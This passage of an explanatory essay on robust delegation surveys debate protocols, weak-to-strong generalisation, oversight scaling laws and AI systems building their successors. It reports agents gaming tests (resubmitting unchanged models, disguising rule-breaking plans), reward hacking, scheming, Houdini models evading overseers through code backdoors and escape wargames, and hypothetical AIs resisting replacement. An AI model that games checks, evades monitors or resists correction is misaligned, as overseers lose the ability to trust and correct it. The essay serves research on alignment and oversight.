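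The theoretical argument comes from the study of how hard problems are to compute. It assumes a judge limited to *polynomial time*, a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Without a debate, she can check a proposed solution to any question in the class NP. If both debaters play perfectly, she can settle any question in PSPACE, a class that includes problems that need only modest memory to solve but may take astronomically long. Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. A program that saw only six pixels of an image identified the digit 59.4% of the time, which rose to 88.9% when two competing agents chose the pixels.

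### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

The theory assumes that the honest debater can always find the flaw in a false argument. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, explain how this fails. Suppose Alice falsely claims that a number x is prime, when it is the product of two very large primes. She divides the numbers below x into ranges and claims that no range contains a factor. A quick test tells Bob that x is not prime, so he knows that one of these claims is false. But finding out which one would mean factoring x, which is too hard for either of them. Whichever range he challenges, Alice splits it again, and he will almost certainly lose. Researchers call this an *obfuscated argument*, and it has also arisen in practice.

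In *prover-estimator debate*, Bob no longer has to find the flaw:

1. Alice splits her claim into subclaims.
2. Bob gives each subclaim a probability of being true.
3. Alice picks a subclaim and may assert that Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. She gains if she is right about the direction and loses if she is wrong.
4. They repeat this on the chosen subclaim until they reach something a human can judge.

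If one of ten subclaims is false and nobody can tell which, Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false. Alice will probably pick a true one, where his probability is off by only 0.1, so she gains little. If she hides the flaw again at the next level, his error there is at most about 0.01.

Bob can also use low probabilities to defeat a good argument that depends on every one of many steps, so the protocol works only for arguments that are *stable*. An argument has stability ρ if its conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε whenever each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε. If two thirds of studies support a drug, the claim that most studies support it has ρ = 4. A chain of 100 steps that must all hold has ρ = 100, so a 1% chance of error in each step may be enough to defeat it. The protocol rejects correct arguments that are unstable because it cannot distinguish them from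 false ones.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Alice with a stable argument can win, and that an honest Bob can hold off a dishonest Alice without vastly more computation than she uses. The guarantee can still be expensive. An honest Alice's expected reward is at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of levels. With ρ = 4 and five levels, that is 1/4,096. Bob has to keep his errors smaller than this, and the bound on his computation grows with the inverse square of the permitted error, which here already gives a factor of about 17 million. It also grows eightfold with each extra subclaim in a round. The proof takes the human's final judgement as correct. (An earlier version defined stability wrongly, which made its main theorem false as stated. Three of the authors found and fixed the error.)

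### Debates with real judges

Early experiments gave conflicting results on whether debate helps judges. According to *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), one group found that debate did not help judges answer questions about a short story, while another found that it did. The second group's judges could not see the story at all, but they could question the debaters and decide when to end the debate. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from debaters quoting passages that the judges had no other way to read.

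*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) removed that advantage by showing the judge the whole problem. A strong model proposes a solution to a programming or logic problem, the same model acts as a critic that agrees or disagrees, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is correct. The paper compares this setup with *consultancy*, in which the proposer defends its solution and there is no critic. The judge's score, macro-F1, gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge cannot do well by approving everything.

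| Task | Strong model | Judge | Change in score with a critic (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 |

The two smallest changes are indistinguishable from zero. In the other three pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. The main benefit was that judges approved fewer wrong solutions. Rebuttals made no measurable difference, so a single independent critique would have done almost as well.

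Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings cannot establish a general rule. Their condition also creates a problem for an initial agent, because she needs a critic more capable than she is and must therefore trust a second successor. Nobody in this experiment asked the critic to mislead the judge.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, collected 507 decisions from people on unfamiliar topics in science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. About half the people began with a false belief. Participants chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI consultant argued for one side instead, accuracy did not change significantly (51.3% before, 48.8% after).

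The gain is encouraging, but a person who gave up a false belief and tossed a coin would achieve about half of it. Carro and colleagues also report that the benefit carried over to related questions, but that rise, from 50.6% to 58.4%, was not statistically significant. Groups did better than individuals, with accuracy rising from 45.8% to 65.3% when several people cast weighted votes.

Results for AI judges were mixed. In one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop was not quite statistically significant. Adding more AI judges did not significantly help. These results matter for plans to automate oversight because people can read only a tiny fraction of the debates that training would require.

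Developers can also use a judge's verdicts to train the debaters. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), one player solves a problem, another criticises the solution, the first replies, and an AI judge decides. Carro and colleagues describe their results as the first evidence that debate training reduces reward hacking (earning reward by exploiting the judge's mistakes) compared with ordinary training on an AI's feedback. They cite an experiment in which debaters trained against a weaker judge became more accurate at mathematics but also learned to exploit the judge.

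### Weak-to-strong generalisation

Amplification and debate try to improve the supervision. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, asked instead what a strong model learns from supervision that stays poor. Their experiment at OpenAI had three steps:

1. They trained a small language model on correct answers and had it label new examples. Its labels contained many mistakes.
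2. They trained a much larger model on those labels.
3. They trained another copy of the larger model on correct answers, to find out how well it could do.

The larger model trained on the flawed labels is the *student*. Its score is the *performance gap recovered*, or PGR:

PGR = (student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (ceiling − supervisor's accuracy).

The ceiling is the accuracy from step 3. If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has closed 15 points of a 30-point gap, so PGR is 50%. A student that only copied its supervisor would score 0. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) distinguishes how far the student gets toward the ceiling, which PGR measures, from whether it beats its supervisor at all.

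Students nearly always beat their supervisors, but by very different amounts.

| Task | PGR with ordinary training | What improved it |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions | Above 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often above 50% for the largest students | Rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers raised the median from about 25% to nearly 80% for the widest gap |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the weakest supervisors, and above 40% for some narrow gaps | Training a series of intermediate models, each on the labels of the one before |
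| Predicting which chatbot answers people prefer | About 10%, and almost never above 20% | First training the student on the text of the answers, without the ratings, added roughly 10 to 20 points |

The last task, building a reward model, is the closest to telling a successor what to value, and it had the worst results. Burns and colleagues did not optimise a chatbot against these reward models, so they did not test whether doing so would lead to overoptimisation.

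Their explanation for the better results is that a large model can already do most of these tasks after its initial training on text, called *pretraining*, so the labels only have to bring the ability out. Larger students were also less likely to repeat their supervisor's mistakes. With longer training, though, students with much weaker supervisors often began to copy those mistakes, and their accuracy fell.

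Burns and colleagues say their experiments differ in two ways from people supervising a superhuman AI. Such an AI will probably be very good at predicting what people would say, so it may imitate their errors more easily than the students imitated a small model's errors. The students' pretraining data also included examples of people performing similar tasks, whereas nobody has written down examples of superhuman work. Both differences could make the results too optimistic. The researchers add that future models may differ from today's in ways they cannot foresee.

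### Which mistakes a student inherits

*On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang et al., 2026) proves for a simplified model that pretraining can put the student close enough to a good solution for weak labels to improve the student. The improvement levels off at a point set by the supervisor's bias. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) likewise treats the effect as drawing out features the strong model already has.

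The student may not need to be stronger than its teacher to outperform it. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) studies a teacher and student that choose from the same set of simple linear models. The student sees a limited number of the teacher's labels, so it cannot reproduce the teacher exactly. If that limit happens to remove more of the teacher's errors than of what the teacher gets right, the student can do better than the teacher without understanding anything the teacher does not.

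Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, show what decides the matter for one type of linear student, which can represent only certain patterns and drops everything else. With errors measured as mean squares, its improvement over its supervisor is:

the part of the supervisor's error that the student cannot represent − the part of the truth that it cannot represent.

An accurate supervisor can therefore be a worse teacher than a less accurate one whose mistakes the student doesn't copy. In one example, two groups of supervisors both have an average error of 5, but the student's error is 3 with one group and 6 with the other.

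Without some correct answers, it isn't always possible to tell whether training will raise or lower the student's error. Li and Cai describe a supervisor and a student whose predictions are compatible with two different truths. Training raises the error from 3.25 to 4.25 under one and lowers it from 11.25 to 8.25 under the other. No number of unlabelled examples can show which truth is the real one. A limited number of reliable labels can, but an initial agent who delegates a question because she can't answer it may not have those either.

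A supervisor may also make the same kinds of mistakes as its student. *CritICL* (2026) compared the errors of a small Qwen model with those of one nearly fifty times larger. The models' rankings of their most common kinds of error had a correlation of 0.79, and seven of the top ten were the same. This makes the small model useful for predicting where the large one will fail, but a poor choice for catching those failures.

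*Allspark* (2026) describes several newer methods that pass on to the student only what the weak model learned from its own training, instead of having the student copy the weak model's answers. In one of these, the student's reward for an answer is the logarithm of the ratio of the weak model's probability of giving that answer after training to its probability before. If the answer became three times as likely, the reward is log 3, or about 1.1. A mistake that the weak model was equally likely to make before and after training gets a reward of zero.

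### How oversight changes as the gap grows

A method that works for a slightly stronger successor may fail for a much stronger one. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, treat oversight as a game between a *Guard* and a usually more capable *Houdini* that tries to defeat it. They borrow the Elo ratings used in chess, where the Guard's chance of winning depends on the two ratings E_G and E_H:

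P(Guard wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)).

Each AI model has a general rating, based on people's votes between chatbots, and a separate rating for each role in four games. In each game, a Guard oversees a Houdini, which tries to evade oversight. The Guard has a 50% chance of winning if their role ratings are equal and a 9% chance if the Houdini's is 400 points higher. Engels and colleagues used the relation between general and role ratings to estimate how often oversight would succeed against a model whose general rating is 400 points above its overseer's.

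| Game | What the Guard has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the secret killer in a group through discussion | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot harmful behaviour hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-playing exercise | 9.4% |

A judge who guesses would be right in 50% of debates, whereas random play almost never wins the other games, so Debate's much higher success rate overstates its advantage. Success generally falls further as the gap widens.

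These estimates assume that people use the best number of intermediate steps. At each step, a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes trusted and oversees the next. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes a similar structure in *recursive reward modelling*, where reward models help train systems that provide the next, more capable reward models.

Suppose the Guard has a 400-point advantage in the game over a Houdini of equal general ability, the target is 800 general points stronger than the first Guard, and game ratings rise one for one with general ratings. A single step succeeds 9% of the time. With two steps of 400 points, each succeeds half the time, so the chance that both succeed is 25%. Four steps raise the overall chance to 33%, but eight lower it to 27%, because the extra safety of each step no longer makes up for the larger number that must all succeed.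 If the Houdini has the advantage at equal ability, extra steps do not help.

The calculation also assumes that a model becomes trustworthy once a Guard has beaten it. But catching a model's backdoor does not improve its goals, and a model that people have only contained may be a bad guard for its successor. Engels and colleagues had to instruct the Houdinis to be deceptive. In Backdoor Code, more capable Houdinis won more often because more of their backdoors worked, not because the working ones were better hidden. The estimates are therefore more convincing as an example of how one might calculate the risk than as a measure of its size.

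### What the experiments keep and leave out

In these experiments, the supervisor cannot judge the work by doing it herself, which is the main difficulty of robust delegation. Researchers can now also make an old worry precise by counting how many of a supervisor's mistakes her successor picks up.

Self-trust is almost entirely absent from these experiments. In Burns's work, the researchers decide whether to rely on the large model, and the small model only supplies labels. The series of chess models comes closest to an agent that hands over to later versions of itself, but no model in the series can prevent the handover.

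The successor also stops changing when the experiment ends. A PGR of 80% describes one student on one set of questions, not what that student would become if it kept learning for years or rewrote itself.

The biggest omission from these experiments is a goal that nobody can state. They all have an answer key, and PGR can't be calculated without one. Even for the reward models, the researchers treated people's recorded preferences as the correct answers. The landowner has no answer key for what counts as "a good place again".

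Burns and colleagues answer this kind of criticism by arguing that earlier researchers either studied the central problem only through theory and toy examples or ran experiments that avoided it. Demski and Garrabrant's paper on embedded agency is among their examples of the first kind. A measurable version of the problem lets researchers find out that they are wrong. Without measurements, nobody would have known that ordinary training recovers so little on reward models, or that critics help some judges and not others. Proofs can be wrong too, as the first version of prover-estimator debate was, but checking a proof does not show whether its assumptions fit real systems.

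The reply is strongest where researchers can gradually make the experiments more realistic. Burns and colleagues suggest, for example, having eight-year-olds supervise the strongest models, which would replace a small model's mistakes with human ones. Researchers could also retest a student after it has learned more. It is harder to see how experiments could gradually approximate an unstated goal, because somebody has to state the goal before anyone can write the answer key.

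## AI systems that build their own successors

Developers already give AI systems part of this research, along with much of the other work of building AI. This joins two of the three cases in a chain, because humans delegate to an AI whose job is to help build and align its more capable successor. The humans then depend on the AI's judgement of its successor as well as on the AI itself.

### How much of the work AI does now

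In September 2026, Anthropic published figures on its own research in a post about measuring the pace of AI development. It used a scale from Epoch AI, a research group, that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL4 the AI "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a human supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February, and did none of it without human involvement (AL5). Anthropic's own models made the ratings, using Slack messages and other internal records as evidence.

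People see little of this work directly. In August, about 30,000 agents were running at any one time on Anthropic's busiest internal platform. An automatic monitor screened more than a billion of their decisions that month and blocked about one in 47,000. Another system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those transcripts reach a human.

METR's later investigation measured the speed of progress instead of AI's share of the work. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR estimated Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. It also found that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important stages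 of training, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*.

The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). Staff who used the best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive. If they are even roughly right, something else is holding progress back, possibly human review of code, which The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes as the new constraint at Anthropic.

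### A basin of good deference

*How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, considers what would happen if people handed over nearly all of this work, including the decision about when to build the next system. The author hopes that an imperfect first AI, if it were aligned, wise and competent enough, would make its successor better in all three respects, and that the successor would do the same in turn. The post calls this a "Basin of Good Deference" because any good enough starting point would lead to better and better successors, just as a ball released anywhere inside a basin rolls towards the bottom.

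Suppose the landowner asks her AI to build a more capable one to restore her plain. An AI inside the basin would notice that it doesn't fully understand what she means by "a good place" and would build a successor that is better at finding out, while one outside it might build a successor that is only better at planting trees.

The idea extends an older one about corrigibility, that an AI which accepts correction would help people make it easier to correct. The author thinks deference needs more than corrigibility, because a corrigible AI with poor judgement could still make a disastrous decision. Judgement also has to improve with each generation, probably by more than it would if developers pursued only capability.

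The post mostly sets aside *scheming*, in which an AI pretends to share people's goals while it waits for a chance to pursue its own. However, the author believes that if a developer took sensible precautions and had months to spare, schemers would probably account for most of the remaining risk.

### What it costs to stay in the basin

Keeping AI systems in the basin takes work that does not make them more capable. The post expresses this work as a percentage of the effort needed to reach a given level of capability, and calls that percentage the *deference-goodness tax*. If a new system takes 1,000 units of research effort to build and another 200 to keep in the basin, the tax is 20%. The tax could be negligible if researchers had already found methods that work at every level of capability, or it could be far above 100%.

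Anthropic reported that in a sample week in July, it devoted about 6% of its computing power for AI research to safety. For research that AI carried out, the share was about 12%. These shares equal about 6 and 14 units for every 100 used for capability. Anthropic considers the figures conservative because it counted work that helped safety and capability equally as capability work, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. Nobody knows how much computing power a developer would need to devote to safety to stay in the basin.

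The tax is ultimately a delay, so the AI needs a lead over less careful rivals and other outside dangers. The author guesses that after a good start, a lead of about a month would give the AI a better than 90% chance of managing the risks, but puts a question mark after the figure. The AI could also gain time, for example by helping governments coordinate or sharing safety methods with rivals.

### Why defer to the least capable AI that suffices

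One recommendation is to defer to an AI only slightly above the minimum capability needed to automate safety research and strategy, and probably no more capable than the best human experts. Such an AI is less likely to scheme than a more capable one, and people can check more of its work. It would also find it harder to seize power if it did scheme, and would do less damage if stolen.

The author expects that even an AI at this level could work more than 30 times as fast as people, so preparing for the handover would take much longer than the AI's first tasks. Suppose people need six months to prepare and would need a year to do the AI's first task themselves. An AI working at 20 times human speed would finish the task in 18 days, and a more capable one working at 500 times human speed would finish in less than a day. Because preparation takes six months either way, using the more capable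 AI would shorten the whole process by less than a tenth. The first AI can also study whether to hand over to a more capable one, with the caution that Salib expects from AI systems in general.

This strategy keeps each increase in capability small but requires more handovers, each of which can go wrong. It may also be impossible. If safety research requires an AI to learn from limited evidence as efficiently as the best experts, the same AI could become vastly superhuman by training on far more data than a person encounters in a lifetime. The author guesses that deference doesn't require this ability, but isn't confident.

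The post's author feels "pretty confident that something like [the basin] is real" but is unsure how it works or how easy it is to reach. Testing is also difficult. If a project would take people several years, checking it may take them years too, so developers would have to infer how an AI behaves on such projects from work they can judge. The author considers deferring in a hurry hugely risky and would much prefer more time. The case for doing it anyway is that a rushed developer may have no better option.

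### Improvement and preservation

The basin argument requires each successor to improve on its predecessor's goals, whereas tiling requires it only to preserve them. If an AI in the basin had a mistake in its goals, it would build a successor in which the mistake is smaller.

But if each generation judges alignment slightly differently from the one before, a long series of apparent improvements could produce an AI that the first AI and its builders would have rejected. Redwood Research proposes that each AI should remain open to correction by a particular group of people, or by a process they run, and should pass this property on. The AI should also still endorse its core preferences after long reflection, while welcoming careful changes that make it better aligned. Openness to correction would therefore have to tile while almost everything else improved. The post contains no proof for the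 basin comparable to the tiling theorems.

### AI systems as alignment researchers

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether AI agents can make other models better aligned. They chose ten known faults, including deception, agreeing with users' false beliefs and complying with disguised harmful requests. For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 had up to 48 hours to improve a small open model. Each agent proposed a training method, ran it for about 30 minutes on one processor, checked the model's scores on three to five tests, and tried again. The researchers kept another test hidden from the agents to check whether the improvement was general.

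For all ten faults, the agents' top method also improved the model's score on the hidden test. Experienced human researchers proposed ideas for seven of the faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea every time, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favored the agents, because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results. The agents' winner was also the best of about 150 scored methods, so its score was probably partly due to luck.

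In these experiments, a strong model trained much weaker ones. Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 train an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which is slightly more capable (158 against 156 on Epoch's index). Sonnet designed the training data, whereas the supervisors in weak-to-strong experiments label answers. It tested over 50 solutions in about 60 hours, and the best reached an alignment score of 65% with only about 2,400 examples. The released version of Opus, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%.

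This resembles a single step inside the basin, but the evidence is limited. The two models were close in capability, and the early version of Opus had already received some training relevant to alignment. The score came from the same kind of automated audit that Sonnet was trying to improve on, and it covered only the ten faults. The researchers also did not test whether the gains would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

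Chen and colleagues confirmed that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping for a luckier score. Others copied the format of the tests or disguised a plan that broke the rules. None of the methods the researchers reported came from cheating, but they note that the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. The model that confirmed the cheating was also Claude Opus 4.8, so it may have shared some of the agents' blind spots.

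All ten faults had tests before the agents began, but *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) is about research that is hard for humans to judge. An AI that isn't trying to sabotage the work could produce a convincing case that its successor is safe, with a serious mistake that neither it nor its supervisors notice. They would then believe they had aligned the successor when they had not. Chen and colleagues add that more capable models may have new faults that no test covers. Some faults may also appear only after days of work, which would make alignment research slower than capability research and raise the deference-goodness tax.

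### Traits that pass between models

A successor can also acquire traits that nobody meant to give it. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described one way this happens, which they called *subliminal learning*. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarises the experimental design. Researchers tell a "teacher" model, for example, that it is obsessed with cats, and have it continue sequences of numbers. They then train a "student" model on the numbers, which never mention cats. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes answers "cats".

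Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1-class models, and also showed it in a small Qwen model. They did not find it when the teacher and student came from different base models, the raw models that developers train further. The effect is therefore more dangerous when an AI produces training data for a modified copy of itself than for an entirely new system. Removing suspicious text from the data would not help, since the numbers look harmless.

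The later paper's title attributes the effect to LoRA, a method that saves compute by training a small number of added parameters and leaving the original ones unchanged. If that is right, the effect may be less of a concern for developers who train the whole model.

Chen and colleagues prohibited training data copied from the agents or any frontier model, which blocks this route from an AI researcher to the model it trains. But about three quarters of the agents' methods used the trained model's own outputs, which could reinforce a trait the model already had.

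### How errors add up over generations

Suppose the first AI is well aligned, and each well-aligned AI has a 5% chance of building a badly aligned successor. If nothing corrects a badly aligned system, the chance that the nth successor is well aligned is 0.95ⁿ. The table compares this case with three kinds of correction.

| What happens | After 10 generations | After 20 | After 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
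| No correction | 60% | 36% | 8% |
| Checks stop 90% of bad successors before the handover, and a good one replaces them | 95% | 90% | 78% |
| Each bad system has a 50% chance of giving way to a good one in the next generation | 91% | 91% | 91% |
| Each good system halves the next one's chance of error | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Checks before the handover reduce the error rate to 0.5%, which slows the decline without stopping it. With recovery afterwards, the decline stops and the share of good systems settles at c/(c + e), where e is the chance of error and c is the chance of recovery. Here that is 0.5/0.55, or about 91%. But a capable AI with the wrong goals may resist replacement, and if c falls to zero, the share of good systems declines as it does in the top row.

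The bottom row is a simple model of the basin. The chance of success levels off because the risks shrink fast enough that their sum stays finite, but later generations cannot undo a failure at the start. With an initial error rate of 20% instead of 5%, the chance of lasting success drops from 90% to 65%. The model also assumes that errors become rarer, which is the point in dispute. If each handover is instead a fifth more likely to fail than the one before, because more capable successors are harder to judge, a chain that starts at 5% has a 24% chance of surviving ten generations.

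The figures in the table also hold only if the checks can, in principle, catch any error. Suppose that one error in five is of a kind that neither the AI nor its supervisors can recognise. Even if they catch all the others, a 1% risk remains at every handover, and the chance that the fiftieth successor is well aligned is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. In the other 39% of cases, no check would have detected the problem.

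## What joining the cases gained and lost

A single theory covering both handovers, from people to an AI and from the AI to its successor, would be very useful. The table shows how far the main results are from providing one.

| Result | AI improving itself | AI building a new AI | Human delegating to AI | What limits it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-based tiling | Yes | Yes | No | The initial agent needs fixed axioms, a goal in formal language and the successor's code |
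| Updateless theorems of 2025 | Yes, in a fair world | Only if the new AI counts as a later moment of the old one | No | One prior and one utility function govern every decision |
| Total trust | Yes, if the goal stays the same | Yes, if the goal is the same | Yes, if the AI shares the human's values | Besides shared values, it assumes logical omniscience, so it cannot represent a successor that has only thought for longer |
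| Quantilizers | For one step | For one step | Yes | Somebody must supply a trusted distribution and estimate its errors, and successors may lack the restraint |
| Decoupled feedback | Unnecessary if the AI can copy its goal | Only if the new AI has to learn its goal from reports | Yes | Errors must belong to particular places, not to the person's beliefs |
| Weak-to-strong training | No, because the supervisor never becomes the student | Yes, in experiments | By analogy | Measuring success requires correct answers |

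The two tiling results need an initial agent with an exact goal, while quantilizers and decoupled feedback are mainly for people who cannot supply one. Total trust covers all three cases, but only by assuming the successor has the right values, and whether it does is much of what someone delegating wants to find out.

Weak-to-strong training is an odd entry in the table because it relied on the cases being alike. OpenAI's researchers used a small AI supervising a larger one as a stand-in for people supervising a superhuman AI.

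Joining the cases contributed little to most of these results. Proof-based tiling, quantilizers and decoupled feedback are older than the name "robust delegation", and total trust came from philosophers who study when to defer to experts. Only the 2025 theorems came from someone who had helped to join the cases.

Joining the cases suggested new questions, such as whether a quantilizer would pass its restraint on to a successor. Someone thinking only about people using a quantilizer would have less reason to ask this. In his 2024 call for collaborators, Demski described this kind of restraint as a critical safety tool and hoped to find a version that tiles. If he succeeded, a result that now works mainly for humans would also cover AI systems that build others.

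### Trust in four directions

Demski and colleagues have made the most direct use of the joined cases. Either party in their definition of trust can be a human or an AI, so they list four uses for tiling theorems:

- *AI trusting AI*: a system has no motive to remove safety properties from its later selves.
- *Humans trusting AI*: people have no reason to wish that they had built the AI differently.
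- *AI trusting humans*: the AI is content to let people make their own choices, including the choice to modify it or shut it down.
- *Agents trusting agents in general*: a decision theory should not recommend replacing itself with a different one.

The last of these is a test of rationality, and causal decision theory fails it in *Newcomb's problem*. An agent can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and a second box containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box only if it expected the agent to take that box alone. An agent that follows causal decision theory takes both, because its choice can't change their contents, so it gets only $1,000. If it could modify itself before the prediction, it would make itself take only the closed box.

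Unlike MIRI's essay, this list puts an AI's later self and a newly built AI under one heading and humans who delegate under another, which is roughly how the table divides them too. It also adds a direction missing from the original three cases by including a more capable party's decision whether to leave a less capable one alone.

That addition is useful because it turns corrigibility into a question about trust. Corrigibility already depended on trust in the off-switch game, where the AI left the decision to the human when it was unsure of its action, but not when it was confident and expected her to make mistakes.

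Under this definition, an AI trusts people only as far as it expects their choices to serve its own goal. A theorem about AI trusting humans would have to cover an AI whose goal is slightly wrong, like the successor that counted plantation pines as woodland, or assume an AI that does not treat its present goal as final.

Demski and colleagues think the question of humans trusting AI may be even more important than that of AI trusting AI. Understanding how AI can trust AI would help preserve safety properties, while understanding how humans can trust AI would help people decide which properties to want. The researchers start with abstract rationality because it is easiest, and hope to make the theorems realistic enough for the other uses.

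Researchers have also carried arguments from one case to another without using a tiling theorem. Salib applied human fears of more capable AI to an AI's own successors. In one of his examples, an AI that makes paper clips builds a stronger system to collect steel, and the new system starts dismantling the hardware its maker runs on. Herrmann and colleagues used results about trusting one's future self to study when a human should delegate to an AI. Each argument depended on a similarity between two cases and would have worked without a theory of all three.

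### Demski's doubts about his own programme

In his 2024 call for collaborators, Demski said he thought the clearest open problems, and the easiest new theorems, were about agents based on logical induction. But he could imagine researchers solving that whole area without learning much about when humans can trust AI, which he equated with the problem of AI safety. His intuition was that such theorems mainly apply to AI systems trusting each other, and only when the AI's values are completely settled.

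He listed several things that a theory would still have to include:

- People may be uncertain about their own values, which CIRL does not allow for. Demski suspected that a theory that did would also solve the problem of corrigibility.
- An AI may serve several people who want different things.
- People and AI may describe the world in different terms. Demski called his ideas about this murky and speculative.
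- Powerful AI systems with different values may need to cooperate.

The landowner has at least the first and third of these difficulties, and would have the second if she shared the plain with her neighbours. The AI that copies its tree-counting code into a successor avoids the first two and has less trouble with the third. Much of what Demski wanted to add therefore distinguishes the human case from the AI ones.

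This is strong evidence against the strong reading of the unity argument, since it comes from Demski, who had good reason to want that reading to be true. It counts less against the weak reading, because he still saw a large overlap between the applications and planned to reach the human case by extending the theory of tiling.

### Whether people need to solve the AI's problem

Paul Christiano agrees that the cases are alike in many ways but draws a different conclusion about what to work on. In *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, he considers an AI that shares our values and estimates things as well as we do. He treats building a new AI and changing itself alike, because in both cases the AI only has to estimate how good a future containing the resulting agent would be. It would therefore weigh the risks of a successor about as well as a human would. He concludes that people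 can leave the problem of stable self-improvement to the first trustworthy AI of human ability.

On this view, joining the cases could misdirect effort. It makes a problem that people can delegate look as urgent as the one they have to solve first, which is how to get an AI that shares their values.

One objection is that an AI may change itself so often that even tiny risks add up. Christiano replies that a few changes would make the original design obsolete. Ten improvements of 30% each make a system more than 13 times as efficient. At the 1% risk per change used in the earlier example, the AI's goals would survive ten changes about 90% of the time. The AI would keep changing after that, but a much better designer would then be managing the risk. Earlier versions could also watch their successors at work before relying on them.

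Another worry is that people might build an AI that rejects some valid form of reasoning and passes the mistake on to every successor. Christiano doubts this, because an AI that aims for accurate predictions has a reason to adopt whatever reasoning produces them. He also thinks an agent should treat its own past judgements much as it treats those of wise peers, as evidence that new considerations can override. So he sees self-trust and trust in others as closely related, though he would not prioritize the work on self-trust.

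His argument depends on how good the first AI is. Estimating "as well as we do" is a low standard if people are bad at judging successors more capable than themselves.

A commenter under Demski's 2024 post suggested another way to avoid the full problem of self-improvement. Researchers could assume that part of the learning method stays fixed, while what the system learns with it can become very powerful. The commenter thought that current deep learning fits this description and that the assumption might make useful guarantees easier to prove.

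Demski asked how anyone would become confident that such a system was not improving itself in a fuller sense. He argued that without knowing what algorithm training had produced, nobody could rule out that it contained agents with their own views about self-improvement. Knowing how the system would behave in the long run would not help, because an interesting system would take too long to reach that point. The commenter replied that good enough guarantees would show that any such agents were too contained to start improving themselves, but the two did not settle the matter.

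Demski's answer is a good reason to consider self-improvement even when the subject is a human using an AI. A developer may intend to rely on a fixed system but actually be relying on one that will change itself. However, this shows only that the cases can occur together, and gives no reason to expect one theory to cover them.

### Whether to study delegation now

People who accept the grouping can still disagree about when to work on it. In *Embedded Agency via Abstraction*, Wentworth argues that most problems of embedded agency reduce to *abstraction*, which means discarding information while keeping what is needed to answer certain questions. For example, a street map leaves out potholes but still gives distances. An embedded agent has to abstract too, because its model is smaller than the world.

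Self-improvement makes this harder because the agent is changing how it makes its maps. Its goals are written in terms of the old map, and it may not be able to translate them safely to the new one. Wentworth called these "level 2" questions and wanted a theory of simpler maps first.

In the comments, Demski agreed that robust delegation was the hard version of the problem but still thought it was central. A theory of single decisions takes an agent's situation and beliefs as given, so it ignores how the agent got there and how it learned to act. We can't expect an agent with limited time to think to get any particular decision right, but we can ask that it improve over time. He also regarded existential risk from AI more as a failure of robust delegation than of decision theory or of modelling the world.

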